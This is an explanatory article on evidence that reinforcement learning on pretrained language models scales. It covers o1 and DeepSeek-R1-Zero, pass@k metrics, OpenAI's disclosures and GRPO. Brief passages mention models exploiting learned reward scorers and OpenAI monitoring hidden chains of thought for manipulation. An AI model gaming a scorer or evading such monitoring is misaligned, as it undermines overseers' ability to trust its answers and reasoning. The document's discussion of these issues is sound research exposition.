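# o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero: evidence that reinforcement learning on pretrained language models scales

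## Pretrained models, reinforcement learning and three meanings of "scales"

o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero are large language models that their developers trained with reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward, to reason through problems in mathematics, programming and science. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced o1 on 12 September 2024. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) it reported that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking about each question, but it kept the training method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek had taken a model trained only to predict text and rewarded it for correct final answers (and for keeping to a set format), without first showing it any worked solutions.

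People cite both results as evidence that reinforcement learning on pretrained language models "scales", meaning roughly that it keeps producing gains as developers put more into it. The word covers several claims, and good evidence for one can be weak evidence for another.

### Base models and supervised fine-tuning

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers pretrain the model by adjusting its parameters, often billions of them, until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. The result, called a base model, continues text plausibly but does not necessarily answer questions. Given "What is 17 × 24?", a base model might write the answer, or it might write four more multiplication questions, because more questions usually come next on a worksheet. *Training language models to follow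 instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes this as a mismatch of objectives, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows the gap by training the model to reproduce example responses that developers have collected. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did this to GPT-3 with about 13,000 prompts and demonstrations from hired contractors. An obvious drawback for hard reasoning is that somebody has to write out the reasoning. DeepSeek also worried that human examples might confine a model to human ways of solving problems, and it skipped SFT for R1-Zero partly for that reason.

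### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score the model's own responses, but no example responses. The model samples several responses to a question, each response receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded responses more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated model.

Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24 and samples eight complete responses, called rollouts, two of which end in the correct answer, 408. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the average is 0.25. A common approach, of which DeepSeek's algorithm GRPO is a version, subtracts the average from each reward, so the correct responses score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The update then raises the probability of everything in the two correct responses, including the working. If both split the problem into 17 × 20 plus 17 ×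 4, the model becomes more likely to split the problem next time, although nobody told it to. A response that reached 408 by a lucky guess would be reinforced in the same way.

Now suppose all eight responses are wrong. Every reward equals the average, 0, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Punishing wrong answers does not help much. If all eight get −1, they still equal their average. If the algorithm skips the comparison with the average and makes all eight less likely, the probability moves to other answers, nearly all of which are also wrong. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which proposes a way to train on problems of this kind, warns that penalising incorrect outputs can make a model worse.

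The base model matters so much because reinforcement learning needs some correct responses to reinforce. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each try, a batch of 16 contains at least one correct response about 97% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, this falls to 1.6%, and if it is zero, more sampling doesn't help. At the start of training, R1-Zero already solved 15.6% of problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics contest.

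Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested the barrier. They gave a small model (1.5 billion parameters, already tuned to follow instructions) a map with ten branches of ten nodes each, and asked for the path from the centre to a named endpoint. The model never found one, and its success rate stayed at zero after ordinary reinforcement learning and after three more elaborate methods meant to reward partial progress or encourage varied attempts. On a map with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%, all four methods worked.

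Adding five-by-five maps to the training data then let the model learn to solve the ten-by-ten ones with the same algorithm and reward. So easier problems can overcome the barrier if they teach the right skill. Two-branch maps did not, since after training that included them, the model often explored two branches of a ten-branch map and then committed to an answer. These results come from one small model on one synthetic puzzle, and 20% should not be read as a threshold, but the mechanism is general.

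### What the reward checks

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward scores the steps. For example, a response to 17 × 24 might compute 17 × 20 = 350 and 17 × 4 = 58, then add them to get 408. The final answer is correct, so the outcome reward is 1, but a process reward would mark the first two steps wrong. Another response might compute 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 78, then add them to get 418. Its outcome reward is 0, which doesn't show that the first step was correct.

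The verifier is whatever does the checking, and the word's meaning has changed. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) used it for a trained model that ranked candidate solutions. The paper also introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that most of the early work relies on. In more recent work, the verifier is usually a program that compares a number with the reference answer or runs code against tests. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) defines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in these terms, with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

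The difference matters under heavy training, because a model can find responses that a learned scorer rates highly for bad reasons. *VeriGate* (2026) treats this as the main problem with relying on learned step-scorers, and DeepSeek gave it as a reason for avoiding learned reward models on reasoning tasks. A program that checks whether the model's answer matches the correct answer, such as 408, is harder to fool, but it doesn't check how the model reached that answer.

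*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, starting from a 70-billion-parameter base model with a few worked examples in its prompt. Training the model on its own solutions that reached the correct answer cut the error rate from 41.5% to 23.5%, close to the 22.3% from training it to imitate human solutions. But 19.8% of its correct-answer solutions contained a mistaken step, against 11.4% for the imitation-trained model. The size of that gap is uncertain because the human raters often disagreed.

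### Counting correct answers

Researchers report accuracy in three ways that can give very different impressions of the same model. Suppose a model answers three problems five times each:

| Correct answer | Five sampled answers | Share correct | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 42, 42, 17, 42, 42 | 80% | 42 (right) |
| 12 | 12, 7, 12, 30, 9 | 40% | 12 (right) |
| 5 | 8, 8, 5, 8, 3 | 20% | 8 (wrong) |

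Pass@1 is the average share of answers that are correct, here 47%, and estimates how often the model is right on a single try. Pass@5 counts a problem as solved if any of the five answers is right, so here it is 100%. Cons@5 scores only the most common answer to each problem, which gives 67%. The second row shows that the most common answer can be right even when most samples are wrong, provided the wrong answers differ from one another.

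*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard formula for pass@k when k is smaller than the number of samples drawn. If c of a problem's n samples are correct, its pass@k is 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include no correct one. In the table, pass@2 is 100%, 70% and 40% for the three problems, an average of 70%.

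Pass@k can rise substantially as k increases, even when successes are rare. Chen and colleagues' code-writing model, Codex, solved 28.8% of their programming problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. One of their example problems had a success rate of 0.005 per sample, which gives roughly a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. Someone still has to recognise the correct sample, so pass@k measures what a model can produce rather than what a user would get. It is also central to a later dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes rare successes common.

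### Before September 2024

Most of the ingredients of o1 and R1-Zero were public by 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a few worked examples in the prompt could get a model to write out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before answering. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, so he has 5 + 6 = 11. On GSM8K, this kind of prompt more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models. Models below roughly 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps and did not benefit. To test whether extra computation alone explained the gain, Wei and colleagues also had models write a row of dots in place of the reasoning. The models did about as well as they did with no reasoning at all.

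Sampling more answers helped too. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) took a majority vote over 40 responses, the idea behind cons@k, and raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. A 20-billion-parameter model gained only about 3 points. The gains from voting level off fairly quickly, at under 100 samples according to course slides from Stanford (2026).

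Reinforcement learning was already standard for a different purpose, fitting models to human preferences. After the SFT stage, Ouyang and colleagues asked people to rank model outputs, trained a reward model to predict the rankings, and used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted score. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), worked well enough that people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the reward only predicted what people would like. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, also distinguishes RLHF from RLVR by whether a learned model or a program assigns the reward.

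The closest ancestor of R1-Zero is probably STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner" (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which was built on GPT-J, a public 6-billion-parameter model. The model attempted many problems with a chain of thought, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the solutions that reached the correct answer. Then they repeated the process with the improved model. Each round looks like SFT, but *STaR* showed that it approximates reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, because discarding a wrong solution amounts to giving it a reward of 0.

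STaR also ran into the zero-reward problem. Once the model stopped solving new problems, it stopped improving. Zelikman and colleagues got around this by revealing the correct answer, having the model write a justification for it, and then training on the justification as if there had been no hint. With this change, accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32% in a single round. On GSM8K, GPT-J improved only from 3.1% to 10.7%. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not begin improving even on arithmetic.

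By 2023 step-level feedback looked more promising than feedback on final answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels on individual solution steps and trained a process reward model on them. When this model chose among many sampled solutions to competition problems, the selected answer was right 78.2% of the time, well above the rates for majority voting and for a reward model trained on final answers. They used the reward models only to pick solutions, not to train the model that generated them, so the experiment left open which kind of reward works better for reinforcement learning.

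### Three claims

The claim that reinforcement learning "scales" may mean that accuracy rises with training compute, which here covers only the reinforcement learning and not pretraining. Training compute increases with longer runs or more samples. The claim may instead mean that accuracy rises with test-time compute, the computation used to answer a question, through either a longer chain of thought or more samples. OpenAI made both claims about o1 in one sentence. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a model whose responses get longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, uses more of both kinds of compute.

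The remaining claim is that the same reinforcement learning yields larger gains on a larger or better base model. The early GSM8K results are consistent with this if gains are measured in percentage points, but not if they are measured relative to starting accuracy. Training on self-generated correct solutions added under 8 percentage points to the accuracy of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, more than tripling it. It added 18 points to Uesato and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model, which went from 58.5% to 76.5%. The comparison is also uncontrolled, because the prompts, the training details and the use of voting all differed. A proper test would hold the training recipe fixed and change only the base model.

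For the two compute claims, it matters that OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy against compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. A steady rise on such a chart means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If every tenfold increase adds 10 points, for example, and 1 unit of compute gives 40% accuracy, then reaching 50% takes 10 units, 60% takes 100 and 70% takes 1,000. On an ordinary axis, the same results would look like a curve that flattens almost immediately. Whether this is good news depends largely on the size of the first unit. A developer that uses a thousandth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining can manage a few tenfold increases, but one that already uses as much for reinforcement learning as for pretraining may not manage even one.

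## What OpenAI disclosed about o1 and what outsiders inferred

Nearly everything public about o1's training comes from OpenAI, which was selling a product and did not want to help its competitors. That is no reason to think its statements are false, and anyone with access to o1 can check its test scores. The claim that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning is harder to check, because only OpenAI could observe the training.

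### The scores

On the day of the announcement OpenAI released only an early version, o1-preview. Most of the headline results belonged to the finished o1, which users did not get until December 2024. OpenAI compared both with GPT-4o, its main model at the time, which answers without a long chain of thought:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
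| AIME 2024, cons@64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| GPQA Diamond, pass@1 | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, cons@64 | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |

Codeforces runs online programming contests and gives entrants a chess-style rating. A rating of 1,673 put o1 at the 89th percentile of human competitors, while GPT-4o was at the 11th. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1 outscored the people with PhDs whom OpenAI had recruited to answer them. In the main text of its post, OpenAI gave GPT-4o's AIME score as 12%, not 9.3%, and did not explain the difference, which matters little. More importantly, OpenAI generally ran o1 at its maximum thinking setting, so an ordinary user would not necessarily have got 74.4%.

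OpenAI reached 93% on the AIME by sampling 1,000 answers to each problem and ranking them with a scoring function it had trained. The scorer had to pick the correct answer, whereas pass@1,000 counts a problem as solved if any of the 1,000 answers is correct. The method gained about 19 points over sampling a single answer but used roughly 1,000 times as much computation.

The comparison between o1-preview and o1 is probably the best evidence in the table about training. Tibor Blaho, who summarised a question-and-answer session with the o1 team in September 2024, reported that o1-preview was an early checkpoint of o1 (a copy saved partway through training) and the same size. If so, further training added about 30 points on the AIME. On GPQA Diamond, it added only 4 points when each model gave a single answer and none when each took a majority vote over its answers.

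The Codeforces gain, from 1,258 to 1,673, is harder to interpret because it may reflect a new tool as well as more training. OpenAI disclosed in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) that it had trained o1 to write and run code while working on a problem, so that o1 could test and repair a program before answering. It had not trained o1-preview to do this.

OpenAI also entered a model in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students. The model, o1-ioi, was a version of o1 that OpenAI had trained further with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. Like the human contestants, it had ten hours to solve six problems and could make up to 50 submissions per problem.

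People at OpenAI designed an elaborate procedure for choosing those submissions. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, plus 256 test inputs. Software grouped programs that gave identical outputs on every input, then ranked the groups using a learned scorer, the model-written tests and the contest's public tests. The model scored 213 points out of 600, which put it at the 49th percentile. Choosing 50 submissions at random would have given 156 points on average.

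When o1-ioi was allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, with no selection, its score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. It had therefore written correct programs worth nearly 150 more points than the selection procedure found within the submission limit. The higher score is best read as a pass@k result, because it depends on the contest's grader to identify the correct programs among thousands of attempts.

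o1-preview's weakest results were in ordinary writing. OpenAI had people compare anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o. The reviewers preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural-language tasks. Many outsiders inferred from this that OpenAI had trained o1 mainly on problems with checkable answers. The inference is reasonable, although more tuning for style may also have helped GPT-4o.

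### Two charts without units

OpenAI supported its claim about compute with two scatter plots of o1's pass@1 accuracy on AIME, one against training compute and the other against test-time compute. Both compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers or units, so readers cannot tell how much compute any point represents.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, points out in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that each plot covers a roughly hundredfold increase in compute. A version that OpenAI published in 2025, with relative numbers on the axes, confirms this but still omits the absolute amounts. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computation goes into AI models, wrote in *How far can reasoning models scale* that it did not know how much compute o1's reasoning training used.

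If the plots are accurate, they show that accuracy kept rising over a hundredfold range of compute with no obvious plateau, which a before-and-after comparison could not have shown. That is real evidence for both compute claims. The plots don't show how many more hundredfold increases anybody could afford, though one number on each axis would have been enough to start working that out.

OpenAI also did not explain whether the dots on the training plot are successive checkpoints from one run or the end points of several runs of different lengths. Separate runs would be better evidence that a developer who plans a larger run gets a better model, because checkpoints would show only that one run had not stalled. OpenAI may well have held thinking time fixed across the plot, but it did not specify how long the model thought at each point, so part of the rise may come from longer chains of thought.

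OpenAI's test-time plot for o1 also lacks a baseline for comparison. Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, compares it with results from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which ran language models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best attempt. On a logarithmic axis, this brute-force method also gives something close to a straight line between about 20% and 80%, so a straight line is poor evidence that a model is doing anything more sophisticated than making repeated attempts. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, because otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop.

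In o1's favour, its plots use pass@1, which scores a single submitted answer, whereas the brute-force curves give credit for the best of many. But a system that privately drafted 50 solutions and returned one would also get a pass@1 score, and in late 2024 many people thought o1 worked in roughly this way.

Outsiders could investigate the test-time claim. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), an early analysis of o1-preview, used the number of hidden tokens, which OpenAI reported to users, to measure how long the model had thought about each question. Outsiders had no similar way to investigate the training claim until other developers trained similar models.

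### What OpenAI kept back

The most conspicuous omission was the chains of thought. OpenAI published a handful of complete examples from o1-preview, but users saw only a model-written summary. OpenAI wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of problems such as manipulation, and it argued that this works only if the model can express its thoughts freely, without being trained to make them comply with policy. It did not want to show users reasoning that had not been trained this way. It also cited competitive advantage, which makes sense because a rival could have used the chains as example responses for supervised fine-tuning. Noam Brown, one of the o1 researchers, compared the decision to keeping a leading model's parameters private.

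The rest of the recipe was missing too. Here is how the September 2024 announcement compares with the guesses that followed:

| | What OpenAI stated | What it withheld | Guesses in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Nothing | Its identity and size, and any fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | GPT-4o, or something no larger |
| Training data | The process was "highly data-efficient" | The problems, how many there were, and whether people wrote example reasoning | Mathematics and code with checkable answers, perhaps plus a few thousand expensive human examples |
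| Reward | Nothing | What earned a reward, and who or what assigned it | Correct final answers, scores for each step, or both |
| Algorithm | "Large-scale" reinforcement learning | Its name and every detail | A standard algorithm, repeated filtering of good answers, or tree search |
| Compute | Accuracy rises with more of it | All amounts | Answers costing 10 to 1,000 times as much as an ordinary model's |
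| Answering | o1 uses a chain of thought and has a maximum thinking setting | What the setting changes | Length of reasoning, or number of candidate steps |
| Raw reasoning | A few examples, and summaries for users | Everything else | One continuous attempt, or the record of a search |

### Search, step rewards or one long chain

Many people expected o1 to use tree search when answering. A program using tree search generates several possible next steps, scores them, continues from the most promising one, and goes back to another if that one fails. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, searched this way before each move, and Brown was known for poker programs that also relied on search.

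In the best-known variety, Monte Carlo tree search, the program repeatedly follows the step with the highest value of w/n + α√(ln N / n). Here n is the number of times it has tried the step, w is how many of those tries succeeded, and N is the number of times it has reached the point just before the step. The first term favours steps that have worked, and the second, weighted by α, favours steps the program has seldom tried. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a proposed roadmap for reproducing o1, treated search as the way o1 thinks, arguing that search scales well and had worked in games. This argument is about what should work, so it is only weak evidence of what OpenAI did.

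The other popular guess was that o1 used process rewards, which could show the model where a long solution went wrong. OpenAI had published the leading work on them, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and its first author, Hunter Lightman, had gone on to work on o1. *OpenR* (2024), an open-source framework released within weeks of o1, combined process supervision with reinforcement learning. Process rewards would also complement tree search, which needs some way to score unfinished solutions.

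In the simplest account, the model writes one long chain of thought, and reinforcement learning trains it using only a check of the final answer. The developer doesn't grade intermediate steps or build a search tree. The model explores within the text, when it writes something like "wait, this is wrong" and starts again. During training, it also explores by sampling many different attempts.

Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter, researchers at Cornell University, set out the candidates in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, a late-2024 lecture based on the public literature, conversations with experts and rumours from social media. They had four:

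- Guess and check, which is essentially STaR on a larger scale. It is simple and had worked before, but Rush and Ritter knew of no evidence that it teaches a model to plan or to correct itself.
- Process rewards, which had a good record of guiding models. The developer would somehow have to merge the model that writes the steps and the model that judges them into one chain of thought.
- Search in the style of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. It had the most impressive results in games but is complicated, and it is expensive to keep many unfinished solutions open. Remarks from OpenAI also pointed away from it.
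- Learning to correct, in which the model trains on text where a failed attempt leads into a successful one. This would explain o1's habit of backtracking, though it had little experimental support.

One way to produce data for learning to correct is to run a tree search and write out the whole search, including dead ends, as a single stream of text. A model trained on such text would backtrack in its chain of thought without running any search when it answers. The few chains of thought that OpenAI published therefore could not show how o1 was trained, because several quite different training methods could have produced them.

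Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, changed his mind over these months. In his first reconstruction, *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, he proposed that o1 was trained with process rewards and ran a branching search at answer time, generating several candidates for each step and rating them. He relied partly on price. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, including hidden reasoning, which was similar to the price of Claude 3 Opus, an expensive model from Anthropic. Lambert thought o1 was no larger than GPT-4o, so he concluded it must be doing extra work for each token. The price was weak evidence for this, since a company with no direct competitor can charge well above cost.

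Lambert's other argument was that OpenAI seemed to need an adjustable setting, such as the number of branches, to produce the test-time chart. By December he had found an explanation that didn't require one. In *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* he suggested that OpenAI could have sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by how long the model happened to think, and plotted the accuracy of each group.

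Lambert's method would take some care, because models tend to think longer about harder problems. If long chains come mostly from hard problems, accuracy could fall with length even when extra thinking helps. The groups would need a similar mix of problems, and Lambert did specify enough samples for each one. His method also fits awkwardly with the "maximal test-time compute setting" in OpenAI's post, which suggests that OpenAI could adjust test-time compute directly. But that setting could simply control how long the model reasons, so it is weak evidence that o1 uses search.

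In his revised account, Lambert still expected OpenAI to use other language models to find where a failed chain went wrong and write a better next step, from which o1 could continue. But he now thought the reward came mostly from checkable final answers, and he had some evidence from his own work. When he and his colleagues ran RLVR on their model Tülu 3 for longer than was useful, it began to write remarks such as "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer.

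Interviews with the o1 team supported the simpler view. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, in *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown recalled long discussions about how to get a model to backtrack and correct itself. The team eventually tried letting the model think for longer, as a baseline, and these behaviours appeared without anyone designing them. Lightman remembered a model that beat all the special-purpose mathematics systems the group had built. Its chains of thought included backtracking, which he had not expected from a model that only predicts the next token.

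The interview is useful testimony about what surprised the researchers, but it gives few details of the method. Lightman mentioned "a bunch of fixes and changes" without saying what they were, and Akkaya would say little more than that reinforcement learning was how o1 had learned to think.

### What later disclosures settled

Of outsiders' guesses about o1, the idea that it runs a built-in tree search when it answers has held up worst. In Blaho's summary, the o1 team insisted that o1 was a model that writes a long chain of thought, not a "system". In December 2024 the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese described the o-series as "just" language models with reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*.

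*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* provides the most detailed evidence. OpenAI attributed the sampling, grouping and ranking procedure to o1-ioi alone, and described o1 as using general-purpose methods and improving its programs "over the course of a single sample". The hand-built procedure raised o1-ioi's Codeforces rating from 1,807 to 2,214, with more than two-thirds of the gain coming from discarding programs that failed the public tests. Yet o3, the model that followed o1, scored 395.64 on the same IOI problems with only 50 submissions and without the procedure. In its chain of thought, o3 often wrote a slow but reliable program and compared the outputs with those of its faster one, so it had learned to do part of what the hand-built procedure did for o1-ioi.

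OpenAI still chose o3's 50 submissions from 1,024 samples, taking those for which the model had used the most computation. This selection method is very simple, but it means the o3 score is not a single-attempt result.

The evidence that OpenAI trained o1 with outcome rewards is good but less direct. In December 2024 OpenAI introduced a service that lets customers train its reasoning models on their own problems. An OpenAI engineer said in the livestream *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* that "we grade the final answer" and then reinforce the lines of thinking that led to correct answers. The grader could give partial credit. In the demonstration, a model listed genes that might explain a patient's symptoms, and it scored about 0.7 when the right gene came second. After training on about 1,100 cases, the small model o1-mini put the right gene first 31% of the time, compared with 25% for the full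 o1.

The engineer added that OpenAI used the same technique to train its own leading models, and he named GPT-4o alongside the o1 series. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so he may have meant only that both involved reinforcement learning. Even taken literally, his statement would not quite settle how OpenAI rewarded o1, because OpenAI could have graded final answers, as it does for customers, and also rewarded individual steps.

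OpenAI supervised some chains of thought directly, at least for safety. Its paper *Deliberative alignment* describes a method that combines process-based and outcome-based supervision. During SFT, the model learns to reproduce chains of thought that contain OpenAI's safety rules and reason about how to apply them. At least some of the o-series models' reasoning therefore came from imitation, though this doesn't show how they learned mathematics. The method is also in tension with OpenAI's September statement that it could not train policy compliance onto the chain of thought.

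OpenAI has not identified o1's starting model or its algorithm, and it has not ruled out process rewards or tree search during training. DeepSeek's failure to get either to work for its own models makes them less likely, but OpenAI may have had better methods or more compute. It is also unclear whether OpenAI used human examples. Lambert first guessed that it had paid skilled people to write long solutions to start the training. In a video quoted by Lambert and by Rush and Ritter, OpenAI said it had found that a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own chains of thought could do "even better" than one trained on chains that people had written. OpenAI could still have started with the human chains and improved on them by reinforcement learning.

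## How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek published its training method. Its January 2025 paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, gave the algorithm, the prompt and the rules for rewards, but not the settings, the size of the question sets or the cost. Those came in September 2025, when Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, retitled *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Its supplement is the most detailed account of the method. Outsiders can now describe the run almost completely, but they still can't repeat it exactly.

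### The base model and the prompt

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a "mixture of experts", which is a network with many specialised parts that activates only a few at a time. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which the company describes as ordinary web pages and e-books. R1-Zero did not start from the instruction-tuned version, which is named DeepSeek-V3.

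The claim that R1-Zero learned without worked solutions applies only to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reports in the supplement that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, so V3-Base had already seen a lot of written-out reasoning. Some web pages in that data also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. According to DeepSeek, this exposure allows the base model to produce plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning then picks out the good ones.

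DeepSeek had to give the base model a suitable text to continue, so it inserted each training question into a template. The template describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant first thinks it through, then answers. The reasoning goes inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. The template ends where the assistant's reply should begin.

The template includes an instruction to reason before answering, which is a simple form of chain-of-thought prompting. It has no instructions to check the work or try a second approach. DeepSeek left out such advice on purpose so that it could observe what the model developed during training.

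### The reward

A program scored each response for accuracy and format. For math problems, the model had to put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, and the program gave 1 if it matched a reference answer and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the program ran the model's code against test cases. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning inside the tags.

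DeepSeek added the correctness and format rewards with equal weight, so Guo and colleagues are not quite accurate when they write in their introduction that the reward depends only on correctness. The format reward probably mattered little after the early steps, though. Once every response to a question follows the format, they all get the same bonus, which cancels out when the algorithm compares them.

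Neither reward depends on the quality of the reasoning, so Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the Nature paper, thinks people should be cautious about the model's chains of thought. He points out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that every token in a correct response gets credit, including tangents and dead ends. He calls it strange to train a model only on outcomes and then believe it has learned something about the process.

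He is clearly right about any single response, but the objection is weaker over millions of responses, because a step that usually leads to wrong answers will appear mostly in wrong responses and so become less probable. Training doesn't correct harmless digressions in this way, or bad steps that the model routinely repairs later.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) comes from earlier DeepSeek work on mathematical models. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model in training. For each question, the model samples a group of G responses, and the algorithm then adjusts the parameters to increase this quantity, averaged over questions:

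(1/G) Σᵢ [ min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − βDᵢ ]

The advantage, Aᵢ, measures how much better response i did than the rest of its group. If rᵢ is its reward, then

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model samples 16 answers to a question and 4 are correct. Ignoring the format reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The division by the standard deviation gives extra weight to whichever outcome is rare:

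| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

The model therefore learns nothing about accuracy from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. When every answer is wrong, this is the zero-reward problem again. It also means that a question stops being useful once the model has mastered it.

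The probability ratio, ρᵢ, is the probability of response i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the version of the model that generated it. The ratio starts at 1. The algorithm increases the total by raising the ratio for responses with a positive advantage and lowering it for those with a negative one.

Clipping limits how far the updates change a response's probability. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 responses at a time and made 16 successive updates from them, so by the later updates the responses came from a slightly outdated model. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer endpoint. If ε is 0.2, for example, once a correct response has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further doesn't increase the total, so the algorithm stops raising it. It likewise stops lowering the probability of a wrong response that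 has become 20% less probable. Because the algorithm takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, the limit doesn't apply in the other direction. If earlier updates have made a correct response less probable, the full correction still applies.

Guo and colleagues do not give ε for R1-Zero. They set it to 10 for the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, the more polished model that followed, and most of the other settings they list for that stage match R1-Zero's. A value of 10 is a very loose limit because it lets a probability rise elevenfold. The lower end of the range, −9, has no effect, since a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. Guo and colleagues warn that a lower ε can cut off learning from many tokens, while a higher one can make training unstable.

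The last term penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference model. If x is the reference model's probability for the response divided by the current model's, then Dᵢ = x − ln x − 1. This is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. For example, it is 0.31 if the reference model's probability is twice the current model's, and 0.19 if it is half. DeepSeek set the penalty's weight, β, to just 0.001.

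DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. Developers often use the starting model as the reference throughout training, which would have kept R1-Zero close to V3-Base. Updating the reference meant the penalty could slow R1-Zero's drift without limiting how far it eventually moved from V3-Base.

Guo and colleagues write the formula with one ratio for a whole response. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) gives the original version, in which each token has its own ratio and all the tokens in a response share the same advantage. The original version also divides by the response's length, which can bias how long responses become. DeepSeek probably ran some token-level version, since its warning about ε refers to tokens.

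### Why DeepSeek did not use PPO

GRPO is a simplification of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm developers had mostly used for reinforcement learning from human feedback. PPO also clips probability ratios, but it estimates advantages with a second network called a value model. The value model predicts from a partly written response how much reward the finished response will get, and a token's advantage depends on whether the response then does better or worse than predicted.

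A value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so DeepSeek would have needed to train a second network about the size of V3-Base. DeepSeek also argues that predicting the reward of an unfinished response is especially hard for long chains of thought, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. GRPO avoids this prediction because it waits for all 16 responses to finish and then compares their rewards.

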